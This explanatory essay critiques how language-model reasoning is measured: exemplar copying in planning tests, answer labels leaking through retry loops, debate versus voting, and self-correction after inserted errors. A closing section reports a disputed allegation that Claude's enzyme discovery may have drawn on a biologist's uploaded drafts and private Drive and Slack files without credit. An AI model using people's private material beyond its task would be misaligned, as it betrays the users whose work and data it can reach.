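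Copying a plan in this way takes some skill, because the model has to replace the right words and recognize the spray bottle when the game mentions it. But a planning test is supposed to measure whether the model can work out which steps achieve the goal, and copying does not require that. A tester can check for copying with a new game that needs the same commands in a different sequence. If the game requires two spray bottles, for example, the player has to go through the four steps twice, and a model that only swaps names will stop after the first bottle.

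### What happened when the exemplars stopped matching

*ReAct* (2022) introduced prompts whose worked examples alternate actions with written thoughts, and the model writes its own thoughts as it acts. The best trial with thoughts succeeded in 71% of AlfWorld games, compared with 45% for the best trial with actions alone. This suggested that the thoughts were helping the model to reason, but the worked examples always came from the same type of task as the new game. AlfWorld has six types: putting an object somewhere; doing so after cleaning it, after heating it or after cooling it; examining an object under a lamp; and putting away two objects.

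Verma and colleagues changed the exemplars but not the new games. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60. The table gives the percentage of games each model solved under the main variations.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
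| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| No thoughts, two failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, with thoughts explaining them | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One of the two from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The placebo replaced every thought with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Verma and colleagues conclude that the position and content of the thoughts matter little, and that success comes from how similar the worked examples are to the new game. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version, also attributes the apparent reasoning to similarity and "approximate retrieval".

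Verma and colleagues overstate their placebo results when they write that performance improved or stayed consistent when the guidance was weaker or irrelevant. That is roughly true of the GPT models, but Claude Opus went from 34 solved games out of 60 to 18, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. The researchers mention this decline without changing their conclusion, and they don't mention that Opus fell just as far when the thoughts explained failed actions.

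The result without thoughts supports Verma and colleagues better than the placebo result does. Opus solved only two fewer games without any exemplar thoughts than with the standard ones, so the standard thoughts can't have helped it much. The placebo text seems to have harmed Opus, perhaps because the model imitated it. The comparison without thoughts is imperfect too, since those exemplars also showed two mistakes to avoid. Verma and colleagues add that GPT-3.5-Instruct followed its own thoughts with an invalid command 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 80% of the time.

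The main result is that all four models' performance collapsed in the last row. One matching exemplar was often enough to prevent this. Verma and colleagues report that replacing one exemplar significantly reduced performance, but only GPT-3.5-Instruct's score fell by much, and Turbo and Opus did slightly better. The three models that could fit a prompt with one exemplar of every type also did about as well as usual with it, so they could evidently pick out the relevant exemplar from six.

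It is less certain that the collapse came from an inability to plan. The prompt for the GPT models contained no list of commands, so the models could learn them only from the exemplars. AlfWorld has separate commands for heating, cooling and cleaning, and the player examines an object by switching on a lamp. When the new game involved heating something, the swapped exemplars showed objects being put away and never included the heating command. The same problem affected five of the six pairings. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that listing the valid actions changes success on AlfWorld and a similar game by about 10 to 20%, even with an exemplar in the prompt. Missing commands could therefore explain some of the collapse, though probably not all of Opus's 50-point fall.

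Two smaller experiments avoid this fault. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate at putting away two objects fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed how to put away one. Those exemplars contain every command needed to put away two objects, and the model only had to repeat the sequence. Its success rate at putting away one object fell from 18% to zero when the exemplars showed how to heat an object before putting it away. Each figure probably rests on about twenty games, but these results are the best evidence in the study that the model was copying.

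The synonym test doesn't deserve much weight. Verma and colleagues evidently replaced "pen" with "ballpointpen" and "pot" with "saucepan" even inside other words, so in their printed exemplar "open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato". A model that copied the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" would never open anything, which may be why Turbo fell to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5-Instruct did fine with the same exemplars.

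All four models also started from surprisingly low scores. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) cites the original ReAct results as 70.9% with Google's PaLM-540B and 78.4% with a version of GPT-3, and notes that they are difficult to reproduce. Yet *ReSpAct* (2024) measured an average of 79.4% for ReAct prompting on 134 games. Formatting was clearly part of the problem in the study by Verma and colleagues. Claude Opus solved nothing with the original prompt until they told it to give one action at a time, and the same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. A low score is poor evidence that a model cannot plan if one sentence about format can change the score this much.

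### Can a model learn a method from exemplars?

A good exemplar should teach a method that also works on larger problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* using Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time to build a required arrangement. They wrote chain-of-thought exemplars, which spell out the intermediate steps, at several levels of generality and compared the prompts on 261 very easy problems. In each problem, every block started on the table and the goal was a single stack in a stated order. The results table shows the percentage of these problems that each model solved.

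| What the prompt contained | Problems it applies to | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | Any | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Exemplars that check each action against the rules | Any formal planning problem | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Exemplars that take every stack apart, then rebuild | All of Blocksworld | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
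| Exemplars that build one stack from the table | Only problems like those tested | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

In Stechly and colleagues' table, the method for all of Blocksworld brought GPT-4 to 51.3%, and Claude Opus did considerably better with it than with the most specific prompt. These results don't support their claim that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the gain from 3.8% to 59.3%. The two methods are nearly the same on these problems, since there are no stacks to take apart. But the models must have recognised that the first half of the general method did not apply, which takes a little more than swapping names.

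The effect of stack height is stronger evidence against the claim that the models learned the method from the examples. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test included stacks of up to 20. With every prompt, accuracy fell sharply once stacks had more than a handful of blocks. Building a taller stack requires no new idea, so a model that had learned the method should have been able to work out each next step.

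A model that has learned the procedure could still make a slip in a long problem. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete three steps without error about 86% of the time, but 20 steps only about 36%. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out with arithmetic. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, solved all 118 single-step sums that can occur in a set of long expressions, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on many of the expressions. They infer that it had not learned the procedure from the worked examples. But simplifying a long expression also requires copying the rest of it correctly at every step, which a test of separate sums doesn't measure, so accumulated slips could still explain the failures.

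GPT-4-Turbo did much better on Coin Flip, where the prompt states who turned a coin over and who did not, and asks whether it is still heads up. With exemplars that earlier researchers had used on problems of up to four steps, its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. Stechly and colleagues point out that this task requires little more than counting. Still, the model applied a procedure to problems far longer than the original ones.

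### Exemplars with mistakes in them

A few exemplars with incorrect reasoning barely reduce a model's accuracy, which suggests that the model doesn't learn its method from the exemplars. When Stechly and colleagues put incorrect reasoning into the Coin Flip exemplars, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.8%. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, it fell from 51.1% to 48.2%.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, found that this tolerance disappears with many wrong exemplars. In some tests they changed only the final answers, and in others they spoiled only the reasoning, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs. Neither change made much difference with four or five exemplars, but with 40, either one roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K's word problems and on questions about dates.

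A few exemplars probably serve mainly to show the model what an answer should look like and prompt it to write out steps. Its ability to do arithmetic comes from training. Yang and colleagues also gave models exemplars from other tasks, such as questions about sports, before GSM8K problems. The models still wrote ordinary mathematical reasoning, and in some cases did almost as well as with mathematical exemplars. As the number of exemplars grows, the model relies more on their content, including their mistakes.

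On Coin Flip, many exemplars with reversed answers led the model to reverse its own answers. These replies were scored as wrong even though the model had correctly learned the rule in the exemplars, so a fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model had stopped reasoning. On GSM8K, the wrong answers in the exemplars were random numbers, so there was no rule to learn and the exemplars interfered.

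These results make it unlikely that a handful of exemplars supplies the reasoning on GSM8K. Two word problems usually need different calculations, so a model can copy little from an exemplar except its layout. In AlfWorld, however, an exemplar of the right type contains nearly the whole solution. Yang and colleagues tested only openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to 40 bad exemplars.

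### Learning from examples is also an ability

People learn from worked examples too, and a model that can solve new problems after seeing two solutions is useful, so it seems unfair to dismiss a success because the model learned from the prompt. A success is a false positive only when the tester credits the model with finding the procedure as well as following it. Choosing examples by how well the model scores with them adds the selection bias described in the previous section.

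Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) argue in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that the usual worked examples make models look less capable than they are, because the examples show only a direct route to the goal, with no search. Their own examples show a search that tries several routes, hits dead ends, returns to earlier positions and regularly restates where everything is. With these, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 35% using ordinary chain-of-thought examples. On Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and plane, its success rate rose from 14% to 80%.

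The searches in the exemplars did not need to be well chosen. On three other tasks, Sel and colleagues replaced searches guided by human intuition with random steps from one successful attempt and four failed ones, always ending with the successful steps. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the success rate was 70% with random searches and 71% with guided ones. The models can't have been copying good search choices, because the random searches contained none. On Blocksworld, the exemplars raised the largest Llama 3.1 model from 25% to 77%, but the smallest only from 4% to 5%. If the exemplars had contained a plan that any model could copy, the small model should have gained more.

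Restating every block's position may have helped by preventing slips, which would fit models' trouble with tall stacks. However, Sel and colleagues took their worked examples from the same domain as the questions, so the results do not show that a model can apply a method to a different kind of problem.

Psychologists have long known that people also often fail to apply a solved example to a problem that looks different on the surface. Sel and colleagues cite 78% as the human success rate on Blocksworld, slightly below GPT-4's score with their exemplars. But the human figure comes from ordinary Blocksworld problems, so it doesn't show how people would do at AlfWorld after seeing two solved games of the wrong type. Presumably few adults who had watched someone put away one bar of soap would be unable to put away two.

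### Do newer models still need matching exemplars?

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that worked examples do not do the reasoning. The study gave each model one attempt at each of 360 newly generated problems across eight planning domains. The prompt formally described the domain, listing every action, when the rules allow it and what it changes. It also included a checklist of common mistakes and two solved problems from domains outside the test. A program checked the models' plans.

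Corrêa and colleagues also ran a version in which random strings replaced the names of all objects, actions and properties, so the models could not rely on the meanings of the words. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each of five models solved. The best conventional planning program solved 234 in each version.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
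| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

One exemplar came from Logistics, which resembles the test's Transport domain, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of the 45 Transport problems and all 45 in Spanner, where the task is to collect spanners and tighten nuts. Missing commands spoiled the AlfWorld experiment, and the formal description prevents that problem. But it can't fully explain the success, because GPT-3.5 had the same description and solved none of the problems.

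Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, which contained up to 477 blocks. The 2024 finding that models fail beyond a handful of blocks therefore no longer holds for the best models. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen to be difficult for conventional planners.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then rebuilding, the method Stechly and colleagues had spelled out in their exemplars. Neither exemplar in Gemini's prompt contained this well-known method, so the newer model probably learned it in training. Someone who doubts that models can plan could say that the help now comes from the training data instead of the prompt.

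The random names offer a partial check on this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning often identified the disguised domain in Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile (a tile-painting domain), but never in the other four. If the model depended on recalling a known method, disguising the names should have hurt it much more in the domains it didn't recognise. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. It might still have used a remembered method without naming the domain, but such a method does not contain the plan for a new problem with hundreds of blocks, so the model still has to work that out.

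AlfWorld prompts have changed too. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the agent starts without any solved games. Its instructions explain the format, and it receives a list of available actions at every turn. The agent can therefore learn the commands without seeing a plan, which was not possible with the 2022 exemplars.

Smaller models still have clear weaknesses in planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models were better at judging whether an action was possible and what would follow from it, as were models that could think at length after seeing worked examples with written reasoning. Neither larger size nor extended thinking with examples helped much with questions about which situations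 a plan could ever reach, or which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point. A prompt that specifically asked for this kind of analysis helped most of the Qwen models but made all three Gemma models worse.

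## What happens when the evaluator's feedback gives the answer away?

Feedback can give the answer away even if the model never sees the answer. In some early experiments on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own work, a program checked each answer and asked for another attempt only if the answer was wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the program asked for a review of every answer, right or wrong, accuracy fell to 38.1%. The model could have achieved most of the rise by blindly ruling out options. The fall is a poor measure of GPT-3.5's reasoning too, because the program told the model to find problems even where there were none.

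### How a retry leaks the label

An oracle label is the correct answer to a test question, when a program or person uses it during the test to decide whether the model should try again. The loop works like this:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A program compares the answer with the label.
3. If the answer is right, the program stops and records a success.
4. If the answer is wrong, the program asks the model to look for problems in it and then answer again.
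5. The program repeats the check until the answer is right or the retries run out.

The model never sees the label, but the label determines when the model stops. The model keeps every right answer because it has no chance to change it. The evaluator asks the model to try again only after a wrong answer, so the request reveals that the last answer was wrong.

The Clever Hans effect is success that depends on a cue the questioner or the test gives by accident. It is named after a horse that benefited from the same kind of leak. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans appeared to do sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. He was actually watching his questioners and stopped when they moved slightly, which they did without meaning to when he reached the right number.

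Suppose that a model's first answers have accuracy *p*, that its retries repair a share *f* of the wrong ones, and that a review would spoil a share *h* of the right ones. With labels, the final accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without labels, the model also reviews its right answers. If it repairs the same share of wrong ones, the final accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *ph*

When labels limit retries to wrong answers, the score can never fall below its starting value, *p*, and it rises if even one retry succeeds. A gain is therefore almost guaranteed, whether or not the model can recognise a mistake. For example, suppose a model starts at 80%, repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. The same behaviour gives a score of 86% with labels, a gain of six points, and 78% without them, a loss of two.

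### What happened without the labels

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using two published methods, RCI and Reflexion, whose developers had reported large improvements. The model had up to two rounds to review its answer, first with labels and then without them. Without labels, it had to decide for itself whether to keep the answer.

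The tests used math word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 GSM8K problems, the full set, and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while GPT-4 answered 200 from each. Both models answered the same 100 HotpotQA questions from memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

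| Model | Test | First answer | With labels | No labels, one review | No labels, two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

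Every score rose, but only with labels. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

They print an example of each kind of change. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18, then corrected the total to $24 when it reviewed the answer. In the other problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated a cost of $75, then wrongly reported a mistake in its calculation during the review. With labels, the program would have stopped after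 the first answer about Terry, and only the successful correction would have affected the score.

The HotpotQA results may also overstate the models' progress because the scoring program required an exact match with the reference answer. A retry could therefore succeed just by rewording a correct answer. Some of GPT-4's rise from 49% to 59% could come from questions it had already answered correctly in different words.

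### How far would blind elimination get?

On a multiple-choice test, a model can benefit from retries without reviewing anything. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If the first answer is wrong, the right one is among the other four, so a blind guess on the first retry succeeds a quarter of the time. If that fails too, three options remain and a second guess succeeds a third of the time. Over two retries, the chance of success is

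1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Correcting half of those answers by elimination would raise its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, within two points of the 89.7% it reached with labels. The 87.9% is calculated from the initial score, and Huang and colleagues did not measure it.

The remaining 1.8 points are about 22 questions, probably slightly more than luck would produce. GPT-3.5 may often have had a reasonable second choice, which would be right more often than a blind guess even if the model found no fault in its earlier reasoning. Blind elimination also assumes that the model never repeats a rejected option. If it picked at random from all five options each time, two retries would correct 36% of the wrong answers and bring the score to 84.5%.

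GPT-4 did worse than blind elimination. In a sample of 200 questions, it repaired 7 of its 36 wrong answers, which raised its accuracy from 82% to 85.5%. Elimination would have repaired 18 on average and raised it to 91%. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to keep its first answer. A model can therefore gain more from labels partly because it changes its answers more readily when challenged.

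With *N* options and *r* retries, blind elimination corrects *r*/(*N* − 1) of the wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, one retry corrects all of them, so a model that always switches when told it is wrong would score 100%. With a thousand possible answers, two retries would correct only 0.2%.

Elimination therefore can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, but fresh attempts might. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with some randomness in its word choice, so it could solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another. If each retry of a failed problem succeeded one time in five, two retries would raise the score from 75.9% to 84.6%, slightly more than the 84.3% GPT-3.5 reached. The review step might therefore have contributed nothing. To find out, a tester could keep the labels and ask the same question again without the review.

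### Did the review request mislead the model?

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by 37.7 points after it reviewed its answers once. The review must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones, which looks like strong evidence that GPT-3.5 could not judge its own answers.

However, the review request implied that the answer was wrong. The version in the printed examples told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer". The program sent this request only after wrong answers when it used labels, but after right answers too when it didn't. Some of the fall without labels may therefore show that GPT-3.5 followed an instruction that was misleading when its answer was right. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the request biased the model towards other options, since the wrong ones in CommonSenseQA often look relevant.

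Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. In one prompt, they told the model that the answer could be correct or incorrect and asked it to report any serious problems. Llama-2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA still fell from 64% to 37.5% after one review, so loaded wording was not its only problem. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84% to 81.5%, then recovered to 83% after a second review. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, it ended at 83.5%, a loss of one correct answer in a sample of 200 questions.

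The evidence that reviews failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm. None of the three requests raised either model's score on either test. Llama-2 clearly got worse with every request, but GPT-4-Turbo's scores mostly stayed the same.

### Debate, voting and a better first prompt

A method can also seem to correct a model's reasoning because the method has more answers to choose from. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and respond again. Huang and colleagues compared this with self-consistency, a majority vote among independent answers. They used an earlier version of GPT-3.5 and all of GSM8K, whereas the original test of debate used 100 problems.

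| Method | Answers generated | Correct on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 82.5 |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2 |
| Majority vote | 6 | 85.3 |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0 |
| Majority vote | 9 | 88.2 |

The debate's developers compared it with a vote among three answers, because three copies of the model took part, and debate scored less than a point higher. But the three copies produce nine answers by the end of the second round, and a vote among nine answers scores 5.2 points higher than the debate. Copies that read each other's answers may converge on the same mistake, whereas independent answers are more likely to be wrong in different ways.

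Neither method used labels, so no answers leaked. Debate improved accuracy, but majority voting improved it more, so the gain should not be credited to criticism. The voting results also make it plausible that fresh attempts explain the gain on GSM8K with labels, since adding two extra answers and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 5.8 points without any review or knowledge of which answers were right.

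In another case, the feedback prompt explained the task more clearly than the original question. CommonGen-Hard gives a model 20 to 30 concepts and asks for coherent sentences that use them. The score is the share of concepts that appear in the text. In Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own output, the first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to be included. The model was then prompted to identify the missing ones. The Self-Refine paper reported a rise from 44% to 67%. With its prompts, a newer GPT-3.5 rose from 53% to 61.1%.

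Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, telling the model to include all the concepts. The model then scored 81.8% on its first attempt, far above the score self-correction had achieved. Applying the same self-correction procedure to these texts lowered the score to 75.1%. Self-correction had originally raised the score by telling the model what the tester wanted.

### When the model is supposed to have a checker

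It is fair to give a model feedback during a test if the same feedback will be available when people use the model. A programmer can run a program to see whether it passes the tests in the specification, so a model that writes code should be allowed to do the same. Huang and colleagues make this exception themselves, and cite earlier work in which models fixed their code much more successfully after seeing the results of running it.

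A developer who sells a system that retries until its code passes should test it with those retries. The result shows how well the model and checker work together. To claim that the model notices its own mistakes, the tester has to remove the checker. As with prompt search, the final score also has to come from held-out tests, not the ones used to decide when the model stops.

For a maths problem with a known answer, the loop has no such practical use, because anyone who has the label already has the answer. The score with labels still shows how often the model can reach the right answer within three attempts. A separate method for recognising right answers could in principle turn that into a real gain.

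### Can newer models correct themselves without labels?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. One reason is that language models write a little at a time, with some randomness, and cannot delete what they have written. A model that can solve a problem may still write a wrong number early on, and it can only correct the mistake by writing more.

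Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, studied this kind of repair by inserting errors. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution. Another model then introduced a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or replacing multiplication with division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it were all its own, with no request to review it. The grader had the correct solution but saw only the finished answer, so it could not signal when to stop.

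In one problem, Eliza's overtime rate was 1.2 times her normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 first calculated an overtime rate of $15 an hour, then corrected it to $12 using the multiplier given in the problem.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with and without an inserted error. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, meaning their developers trained them to write long workings before they answer.

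| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error inserted | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

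Silver and colleagues call the self-correction they observed "robust", which overstates the results for most of these models. On GSM8K, the six models other than R1 lost 61.6 points on average, and the three smallest solved only about one problem in ten. Some of those successes may come from inserted errors that did not affect the final answer. R1, however, lost only 7 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500, so it must have overcome most of the errors that mattered, without labels or a request to check.

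Memory could also help a model recover. If it has seen a GSM8K problem in training, it may recall the answer and ignore the faulty working. Silver and colleagues also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, which contains altered versions of GSM8K problems, and compared the results with those on the matching originals. After an inserted error, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 did at least as well on the altered versions, so memory probably doesn't explain their recovery. R1 solved 90% of the originals and 80% of the altered problems. The samples were small and 80% is still a high recovery rate, but memory may have raised R1's GSM8K scores a little.

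QwQ solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems after an error in its own text, but only 24% when it continued another model's faulty solution. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ began its usual self-checking only when the preceding text was in a suitable style. R1 solved 87% even when it continued another model's text.

It is less clear how well these models catch their own natural mistakes. An overtime rate that contradicts the question is easy to spot by rereading, but a model that has misunderstood the question may misunderstand it again. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that errors written by another model may be artificially easy to notice, and that changes to single numbers or operations don't test whether a model can abandon a bad approach. An earlier version of their experiment, which used two other sets of problems and inserted errors differently, gave inconclusive results.

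The title of the 2023 paper says that language models cannot correct their own reasoning "yet", but the best models now can, at least when the error is a slip in a calculation. Silver and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Developers therefore still use correct answers, but during training. If the test problems are new and the model gets no feedback on them, any corrections are its own.

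R1's success does not strengthen the earlier results with labels as evidence, because GPT-3.5's rise to 89.7% would have been about as large if the model had been guessing.

### When a person steers the model

A person who already knows the answer can run the same loop in conversation by replying "are you sure?" to a wrong answer and "great" to a right one, then publish the exchange as an example of the model's reasoning. They may do this without intending to help the model, just as Hans's questioners didn't intend to help him.

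Comments on individual steps leak much more than a verdict on the whole answer. Suppose a puzzle requires ten decisions with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 possible solutions is right. A model that guesses blindly and is told only whether its complete solution is right will need about 512 attempts on average. If the evaluator instead objects as soon as a decision is wrong, the model can switch to the other option each time, so at most ten objections give it the entire solution without the evaluator stating any of it.

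People evaluating a model's answer usually say more than "wrong". They might suggest a simpler case, name a useful theorem or ask the model to recheck a particular line. This help is reasonable when the aim is to solve the problem, and the model may still do difficult work with it. But the transcript shows what the person and the model achieved together, so a reader can't easily tell how much the model would have achieved alone.

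The questioner can only steer the model towards an answer that they know or can recognise. Someone who asks an open question can still narrow the search by choosing where the model looks, but they can't signal that it is getting close to the answer unless they can tell that it is.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, a dispute over a biology discovery raised a similar question about credit. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists adapted for gene editing. The new system, which Anthropic named ART, is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

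About 950 Claude agents (copies of the model that can plan and carry out tasks) searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours. According to *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the scientists asked for new reverse transcriptase systems and suggested looking for unstudied genes next to the enzyme. The agents narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent read a stretch of viral DNA as plain text, noticed a short repeated sequence, and called it "spectacular" in its notes. The instructions had not mentioned repeated sequences.

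The enzyme itself was already known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue. Nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results.

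Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his statement that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. He gave more detail in other accounts:

- He first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian report. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude.
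- In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he calls it "essentially the same finding" and denies that the two groups had merely studied related proteins.
- In an interview with the news agency Anadolu that appears in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), a Turkish report, he says that Claude could also read parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages. He adds that he can't say for certain whether it drew on his unpublished work.

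Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. According to The Insider, the company also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

This is a dispute about credit, and neither side has run a controlled test. Both accounts could be largely true. Mestre's group may have found the system first without publishing it, and Claude may have found it again without using their work. The two groups describe the same genes in the same viruses, but this is weaker evidence of a leak than it sounds, because two independent searches would also describe the same genes if they found repeats that are really there. Matching mistakes or arbitrary choices would be stronger evidence, because independent researchers would be less likely to share them.

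Mestre's objection to calling the discovery autonomous doesn't depend on a leak. He told Anadolu, as Sabah reports, that Claude had received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already computed. Both count as help, and choosing a promising place to look is an important part of research. According to Anthropic, its scientists chose the field and the agents found the pattern. If the scientists did not know about the repeats, they could not have guided Claude towards them as Hans's questioners guided him towards a number.

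Having 950 agents search doesn't make the finding a false positive either. Some were bound to report something that looked interesting, but anyone with the DNA sequence can check whether the repeats exist. The number of agents matters more for judging how reliably Claude makes such finds, because one agent's success doesn't show how often another run with the same instructions would notice the pattern.

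A rerun could help settle whether Mestre's work mattered. Anthropic could give the same instructions and database to a model that had no access to his files and finished training before he shared his drafts. If that model also found the repeats, it would have done so without his drafts. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

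## Can cues in the test question pass for reasoning?

A question can give away the answer through its wording, its resemblance to a well-known puzzle or an outright hint. Hints have the clearest effect. GPT-4o solved 68 of 100 competition maths problems when the prompt stated the answer, compared with 17 when it didn't. Familiar story patterns probably explain much of GPT-3.5's early success on tests of whether it could track other people's beliefs, and they sometimes misled GPT-4 too. Many benchmarks contain words that give away the answer, but it is much less certain that language models rely on them.

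### Words that predict the answer

People who write test questions can leave clues without noticing. If the false statements in a true-or-false test contain "not" more often than the true ones, a program can score well just by looking for that word. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues searched for such clues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects including causal, moral, spatial, legal and logical reasoning.

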